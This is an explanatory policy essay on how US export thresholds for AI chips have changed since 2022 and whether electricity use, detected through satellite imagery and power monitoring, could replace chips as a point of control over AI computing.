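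## How export thresholds for AI chips have changed since 2022

In the 1990s the United States kept raising its MTOPS limit as ordinary computers caught up with it. Since 2022 it has instead kept its original limit for a single AI chip, made some licences easier to get, and added limits on memory and on whole data centres.

| Date of rule | Threshold | What regulators measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Speed score of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | One chip |
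| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a performance density of 5.92 | One chip |
| December 2024 | 2 GB/s per square millimetre | One stack of high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 (never enforced) | 790 million TPP through 2027 | One country's imports |
| January 2026 | Below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth | One chip, for easier licensing |
| November 2026 | 12 million TPP | A data centre's service to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries |

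### Chips with slower links

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if its speed score was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes (GB) a second. The speed score was calculated in much the same way as TPP. Nvidia's A100 scored about 5,000 and had 600 GB/s links, so the rule only just covered it.

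BIS planned to refuse most applications. It argued that China was using advanced chips to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own people.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by making a chip that failed one of them. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed to 400 GB/s without reducing its computing speed, and sold it in China as the A800. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. Intel also made versions of its AI chips for China by disabling links and processing cores, according to CSET.

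A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the link-speed condition, so the A800 and H800 needed licences because of their processing speed alone.

They also added a limit on performance density (TPP divided by chip area). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this was to stop buyers from combining several smaller chips to get the power of a restricted one. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 811 square millimetres has a density of 5.92. If its designer splits it into three, each piece has a TPP of 1,600 and the same density, so it still needs a licence. Splitting it into four brings each piece below 1,600, so it doesn't need a licence, but the buyer then has to connect four times as many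 chips.

Somewhat weaker data-centre chips could go to China if the exporter notified BIS and the agency did not object within 25 days. The lower limit for this group was a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, but it reads memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so it can generate text for a single user faster.

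### Gaming cards and ordinary processors

The link-speed condition had spared gaming cards because their links are slow. Without it, Nvidia's RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,300, was over the limit. BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, explaining that it wanted to avoid catching a growing number of them in future. Faster gaming cards had to go through the notification procedure, and Nvidia made a slower card, the RTX 4090D, for Chinese buyers.

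The RTX 5090 is about 40% over the limit. It performs 1,700 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 6,800. Its TPP at 16 bits is only about 3,400, but exporters must use the highest figure. This gaming card, which cost under $2,500 in 2025, has a higher TPP than the A100, the data-centre chip that the 2022 rule only just covered.

The limit also covers some general-purpose processors (CPUs), probably by accident. CSET checked more than 900 AI chip products and found that three Tachyum processors and Tesla's D1 may need a full licence to be exported to China, while 13 Intel Xeon processors appear to need notification. Designers have been adding circuits for multiplying grids of numbers so that CPUs can run AI models without a separate accelerator. CSET therefore expects more CPUs to cross the limit, and expects American companies to disable these circuits in chips for China.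 Intel did something similar when it disabled a set of AI-related instructions on its 2021 processors, first through software and later in the hardware.

The 2022 rule also set a much lower limit, starting at 8 trillion operations a second, for exports to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. This limit had the same problem sooner, because many phones already exceeded it. In 2023 BIS let chips covered by this limit qualify for an existing exception for consumer devices.

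### Memory and national quotas

A country that cannot import accelerators can try to make its own, but competitive accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added a licence requirement for HBM that delivers more than 2 GB a second per square millimetre, a threshold low enough to cover all the HBM then in production. BIS said it added the requirement because advanced AI models need this memory and China was trying to build a chip industry that did not depend on foreign suppliers.

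In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). Eighteen allied countries could use an exception, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). China and other arms-embargoed countries still faced the strictest rules. Every other country got a quota of 790 million total processing performance (TPP) through 2027.

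Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts a country's quota at roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs and says a government could double it by making certain commitments to the United States. BIS would normally approve applications within the quota and refuse them once it was used up, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Dept Global Restrictions on AI Technologies* (2025). The quota counted total processing performance (TPP), so faster chips would have filled it sooner. It would have allowed 50,000 H100s but only about 13,000 GB300s, which have a TPP of about 60,000 each.

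Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed most of it only in November 2026.

### Easier licences under the same limit

The limit of 4,800 stayed in place through all these changes. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) still gave it as the basic threshold in the year Nvidia began selling the GB300, whose rating is more than 12 times the limit.

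In January 2026 BIS kept the limit but changed how it reviews license applications. Officials now review applications to ship a chip from the United States to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS probably chose 21,000 to include it. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of 36,000 and bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s, exceeds both thresholds.

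An exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay orders from American customers, and shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of what those customers have received. An independent laboratory must also test samples in the United States before the chips leave for China. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that chips made abroad would presumably incur a 25% tariff when they arrived for testing. BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year. The Chinese government may also limit sales, since it reportedly told companies that it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as academic research.

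The 2022 limit was 30% of the TPP of the H100, the best chip then on sale. The new limit for easier licensing is 35% of the GB300's TPP. In practice, BIS has let the chips China might be able to buy improve about as fast as the best chips, though it has not announced a formula.

### Access through data centres

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent abroad the chips it could not import. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

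The new rule requires a licence for chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes this as a logical extension of the existing controls, because companies can use rented chips to train and run models with military uses. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts.

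Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share resources and work as one. The rule also applies to a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive. Operators who already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises them to address the threshold and how BIS combines sites.

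Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s but only 87 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, slightly more than one rack of 72. Each Rubin chip has a TPP of about 138,000, based on its published speeds.

### Each kind of threshold after 20 years

Regulators could keep the limit for a single chip fixed, tie it to the best chip on sale, or limit the total computing power available to each user. The table projects all three from 2026 to 2046. It sets the limit tied to the best chip at a third of that chip's TPP, and the limit for each user at 12 million TPP. In the faster case, the TPP of new chips doubles every 2.5 years, the long-run rate for price-performance. Growth at this rate through 2046 would use up most of the improvement in 4-bit arithmetic that Ho and colleagues' central estimate leaves for conventional chips.

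| | 2026 | 2046, doubling every 5 years | 2046, doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of the top gaming card | 6,800 | 110,000 | 1.7 million |
| TPP of the best AI chip | 138,000 | 2.2 million | 35 million |
| Fixed limit for one chip | 4,800 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Indexed limit for one chip | 46,000 | 740,000 | 12 million |
| Gaming cards that supply 12 million TPP | 1,760 | 110 | 7 |
| Best AI chips that supply 12 million TPP | 87 | 5 | Less than 1 |

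A fixed limit would eventually cover almost everything. At the RTX 5090's price, 4,800 TPP costs about $1,800. If price-performance improved at the same rates, it would cost $110 after 20 years in the slower case and $7 in the faster one, so the limit would probably cover phones and many household devices. No customs service could check them all. Exempting consumer products would keep the rule workable, but in the faster case one exempt gaming card would be as powerful as a dozen of today's Rubins. The density rule would not stop someone from combining chips with a TPP just under 1,600. Almost 120,000 of them would match 12,000 H100s, and they would be cheap by then, though very hard to run as one machine.

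An indexed limit would cover only products near the top of the market, so most sellers could ignore it. But a buyer limited to chips a third as fast could buy three times as many, so the rule would also need to limit quantity, as the 50% ceiling in the January 2026 rule does. An indexed limit would also do little to prevent a use that needs a fixed amount of computing power. Matching 12,000 H100s takes about 4,100 chips at today's indexed limit, but as the limit rises, it would take only 260 in the slower case and 16 in the faster one. If regulators ranked chips by TPP alone, manufacturers could also keep improving memory in the chips they were free to sell, as Nvidia did with the H20.

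A limit on each user's total computing power means the same thing whichever chips supply it. At full rated speed on 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP can perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations a year, so a user would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶. That would still be true in 2046, although better algorithms would let the user achieve more with those operations. But far more people would be able to exceed the limit. In the faster case, a single top AI chip would be well over it, and so would eight gaming cards in a house. Regulators would have to either monitor households or apply the limit only to companies that rent out computing power.

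They would also have to know who each user is. Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company might rent from several unconnected data centres and stay below 12 million TPP at each. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders set a limit for each buyer instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the exception covered exports but not later transfers within a country, so it did not allow several buyers to pool their chips. Enforcing this restriction would still require tracing the chips after delivery.

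### Whether to raise the limits

Companies that want higher limits point to lost sales and rival suppliers. One argued, in comments that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarised in 2023, that American firms often reinvest their Chinese revenue in research. Another reported that the controls had significantly helped Chinese materials suppliers. BIS accepted that Chinese companies might try to fill gaps in the market. CSET notes that Intel got 27% of its 2023 revenue from China, and warns that even narrow limits could lead Chinese customers to switch to domestic processors because they fear losing access to foreign ones.

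These arguments are strongest for CPUs and gaming cards, which have large civilian markets. They are weaker for the best accelerators, because Huawei still produces only about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. China's reluctance to approve H200 imports also suggests that higher limits would not bring back all the lost sales.

The main argument for keeping the limits fixed is that a chip remains just as useful for designing weapons after a better one goes on sale. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected the earlier "sliding scale" approach of staying a couple of generations ahead and wanted as large a lead as possible. In January 2026, by contrast, BIS gave an aim that suits an indexed limit, explaining that its conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

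However, a fixed limit helps only while officials can enforce it. The limit of 4,800 can still delay an army that needs thousands of accelerators, because the army would have to smuggle them in or find another supplier. The limit does little to stop a small laboratory that needs a few gaming cards, which a traveller can carry in a suitcase.

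## Whether electricity could replace chips as the point of control

If AI chips became cheap commodities, governments might try to control the electricity that runs them instead. A traveller can carry a few gaming cards in a suitcase, but running thousands of them takes megawatts of electricity, which is much harder to hide. Controlling electricity would work best if it became the main cost of computing, which may never happen, and if officials could tell who was using a lot of it for AI, which is possible only for large sites.

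### When electricity would cost more than the chip

An H100 that cost $26,000 in 2025 and works for five years costs $5,200 a year, about six times the $860 a year that its electricity costs. Suppose the price of a given amount of computing power halves every two years, and the energy it needs halves every three. The chip's cost then halves relative to the cost of electricity every six years, because 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Closing a sixfold gap takes about 2.6 halvings, so the two costs would meet in about 15 years.

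Small changes in the rates change the answer a lot. For example, if energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, the rate Epoch AI found, the energy per operation halves about every two years instead of every three.

| Yearly growth in computing power per dollar | Yearly growth in energy efficiency | Years until power costs as much as the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 49% (recent rate) | 26% (doubling every 3 years) | 11 |
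| 41% (doubling every 2 years) | 26% | 15–16 |
| 49% | 40% | 29 |
| 32% (long-run rate) | 40% | Never |

In the last row, electricity becomes a smaller part of the cost each year.

Price per watt is a simpler way to check this. An H100 at $26,000 costs $37 per watt of power it draws, while five years of electricity costs about $6 per watt, including power for cooling and other equipment. The two costs would be equal if chips sold for about $6 a watt. The table combines Nvidia's power ratings with prices in 2025 dollars, calculated from Epoch AI's figures for performance per dollar.

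| Chip | Price | Power | Price per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | $7,700 | 300 watts | $26 |
| A100 (2020) | $12,600 | 400 watts | $32 |
| H100 (2022), at its 2025 price | $26,000 | 700 watts | $37 |
| GB300 (2025) | $42,000 | 1,400 watts | $30 |

The GB300 costs slightly more per watt than the P100 did nine years earlier. Over that period, performance per dollar improved 37-fold and performance per watt improved about 43-fold. This comparison therefore doesn't support the assumption behind the 15-year estimate that chip prices fall faster than energy use.

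Complete systems have also become more expensive per watt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in November 2025 that the company's share of a one-gigawatt data centre was worth $20 billion to $25 billion with the H100's generation and about $30 billion with Grace Blackwell, according to Rev's *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2025). He said the figure would probably be higher with Rubin. Huang has an interest in promising investors more revenue per gigawatt, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found a similar pattern. The hardware cost of leading machines doubled every year and their power needs doubled every 13 months, so the cost per watt rose by about 5% a year.

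Competition could lower the price of chips per watt much faster than engineering has. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, which draws about 1,000 watts, costs $6,400 to make. If rivals forced Nvidia to sell it near cost, the price would be a little over $6 a watt, and five years of electricity would cost about as much as the chip. Spending on electricity could therefore catch up with spending on chips within a few years if chips became commodities.

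Used chips may be the first to cost less per year than the electricity they use. Someone who bought an old H100 for $2,150 and ran it for three years would pay about $720 a year for the chip, less than its yearly electricity bill.

### Electricity's share of a data centre's costs

Chips and electricity are only part of what a data centre costs. Epoch AI models an American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, which costs its owner about $8.5 billion a year. Electricity accounts for about $590 million of that, or 7%, assuming that it costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, and that cooling and other losses add 14%. If the computing equipment lasted seven years, the total would fall to $7 billion a year and electricity's share would rise to about 8%.

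Even if chips were free, electricity might not be the largest cost of an AI data centre. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, Huang estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. If about $30 billion of that goes to Nvidia, at least $20 billion is spent on everything else, including the building, cooling and electrical equipment. In Epoch AI's model, wear and financing cost about 13% of a building's cost each year. At that rate, $20 billion comes to $2.6 billion a year, more than four times the electricity bill. A small group with an empty warehouse could spend far less on the building, so electricity would be a larger share of its costs.

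A tax on electricity would do little to deter a large AI company. Doubling the price of power would add about 7% to the cost of the data centre in Epoch AI's model. Delaying the data centre's connection to the grid would hurt the company more, because expensive chips would sit idle.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much such delays matter. Getting a grid connection takes more than five years in some American regions, and buyers of gas turbines may wait four to seven. A solar farm with batteries takes about two years to build. In West Texas, its power would cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in the cheaper of two designs, several times the price of grid power in much of the state. But an H100, including its share of the facility's power use, needs at most about 1.3 kilowatt-hours per hour. The solar power would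 therefore cost about 35 cents per hour of computing, which rents for $2.40. Once Newkirk and colleagues counted the value of lost computing time, solar power with batteries was the cheapest option in 85% of the locations they modelled.

Control over grid connections can therefore slow a company down, but it also gives the company a reason to generate its own power.

### How outsiders find large data centres

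A large data centre needs a lot of outdoor equipment to remove its heat. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI counts cooling units and their fans in satellite images to estimate a site's power use. Epoch AI combines these images with building permits and company disclosures, according to its *Methodology*. The resulting database covers 96 AI data centres with a total capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

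Satellite images can also correct companies' announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined xAI's Colossus site in Memphis and Khazna's Ajman site in the United Arab Emirates, and found that announcements, official construction timelines and permits did not always match the satellite images.

Transmission lines and substations, which convert high-voltage power for local use, also reveal large sites. A company could bury the lines, but Scher and colleagues point out that the digging would take a long time and be visible in satellite images. They suggest that inspectors visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre.

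Large AI projects may also disturb the local grid. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026) found that power quality worsened significantly near data centres around the time of large model releases. A developer could reduce this disturbance, and so make it harder to detect, by generating more power on site.

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, its power use may reveal what the chips are doing. Chips in a training run pause to exchange results, often about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, showed in simulations that a meter outside the operator's control could usually detect this rhythm. They have not yet tested the method on a real data centre, and other machines that cycle regularly could set off false alarms.

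### Where detection by power fails

*How to Catch a GPU* puts the lower limit for reliably detecting data centres by satellite at about 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s. In a test, software for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and large cooling towers look unusual beside a building that small. A 1-megawatt site needs only the kind of chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kilowatts, the cluster fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

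Electricity records have the same problem, because many customers besides AI data centres use a lot of power day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts, and chemical plants, paper mills and chip factories also run continuously. A load of 100 kilowatts would not stand out among the millions of commercial customers in the United States alone. Officials would have to inspect an enormous number of innocent businesses or accept missing small clusters.

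An owner can also stay out of utility records by generating power on site. Ostrovsky reports that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government might be able to secretly power 100,000 H100s, which need about 130 megawatts.

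Generating power takes space, however. A solar farm that ran a 1-megawatt cluster day and night would need several megawatts of panels, at about four acres per megawatt. Satellite images could show the panels, but not what they powered.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite and infrared images with inspections and records from data-centre suppliers. Inspectors could also compare a declared data centre with its building plans to check for hidden rooms. These checks would help find small clusters that power records miss, but only if investigators had a reason to look at the right building or supplier.

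### Limits on megawatts

*How to Catch a GPU* reviewed eight treaty proposals, five of which include monitoring of power use. None sets its limit in watts. The four that give numerical limits state them in operations, operations per second or a number of H100s, and use power monitoring to find places that might be breaking those limits.

Some American states have begun to regulate data centres by the power they use, though for reasons other than controlling AI. In July 2026 New York became the first state to stop new ones, with a one-year moratorium on those that draw 50 megawatts or more (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York freezes new data centres for a year*). Officials will use the time to study effects on the electricity grid, water, air quality and climate goals (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Legislators in 14 states have introduced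 bills to restrict new data centres.

*Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026) describes a New York bill that would require large data centres to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. In early December, a bill with strict rules for data centres was on its way to New York's governor (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*). Texas now requires developers to disclose more information before they build (Combs, 2026, *Texas to slow down data centre construction amid AI boom*).

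These measures show that a government can refuse or delay a large data centre because of its power use, but a 50-megawatt limit still allows a lot of AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use about 41% of a data centre's power. At that share, a 50-megawatt site could run about 8,900 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, with a combined TPP of about 1.2 billion, which is 100 times the threshold in the US export rule of November 2026. A company could also build several sites just below the limit and connect them.

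A limit in watts also allows more computing as chips become more efficient. If efficiency grows by 40% a year, regulators would have to cut the limit by 29% a year to keep the permitted computing power the same. A limit of 50 megawatts would fall to 10 megawatts in less than five years, and satellites would then start to miss sites that broke the rule.

### A megawatt cluster that shrinks to a household load

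A cluster of 760 H100s, the threshold in the November 2026 rule, draws about 1 megawatt. A cluster of 12,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The table shows how much power it would take to match each cluster as chips became more efficient, assuming that cooling and other equipment improve at the same rate.

| Efficiency compared with an H100 | Power for the work of 760 H100s | Power for the work of 12,000 H100s |
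|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 megawatt | 16 megawatts |
| 8 times | 125 kilowatts | 2 megawatts |
| 50 times | 20 kilowatts | 310 kilowatts |
| 200 times | 5 kilowatts | 79 kilowatts |

Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for conventional chips is about 200 times the H100's efficiency. At that limit, the smaller cluster would draw 5 kilowatts. The average American home averages about 1.2 kilowatts over a day but can easily draw 5 when the oven and air conditioning are on, so a power company would have no reason to suspect AI. Even the larger cluster would use less power than many supermarkets.

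The largest AI projects should remain visible for as long as they keep growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record for power has doubled every ten months. Companies are adding chips faster than chips are becoming more efficient. Ostrovsky expects that training a frontier model could take 10 gigawatts by 2030 if current trends continue, more than the largest American power plant can generate. Growth at this pace cannot last for decades, but a project that used even a hundredth of those 10 gigawatts would still be easy to find.

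But power use cannot show whether someone has as much computing capacity as today's leaders. With chips 200 times as efficient as the H100, a 10-megawatt site could match Colossus 2, which has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If a long pause capped computing at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, the power needed to reach that cap would eventually fall from 131 megawatts to about 660 kilowatts.

Once conventional chips stopped becoming more efficient, a limit on power would set a fixed limit on computing. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of that efficiency limit, a 10-megawatt data centre could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a day at full speed, so power monitoring would be almost useless against a dangerous system that needed no more computing than that. Performing 10³² operations in a year would take about 27 gigawatts, which is more than twice New York City's peak demand and would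 be impossible to hide.
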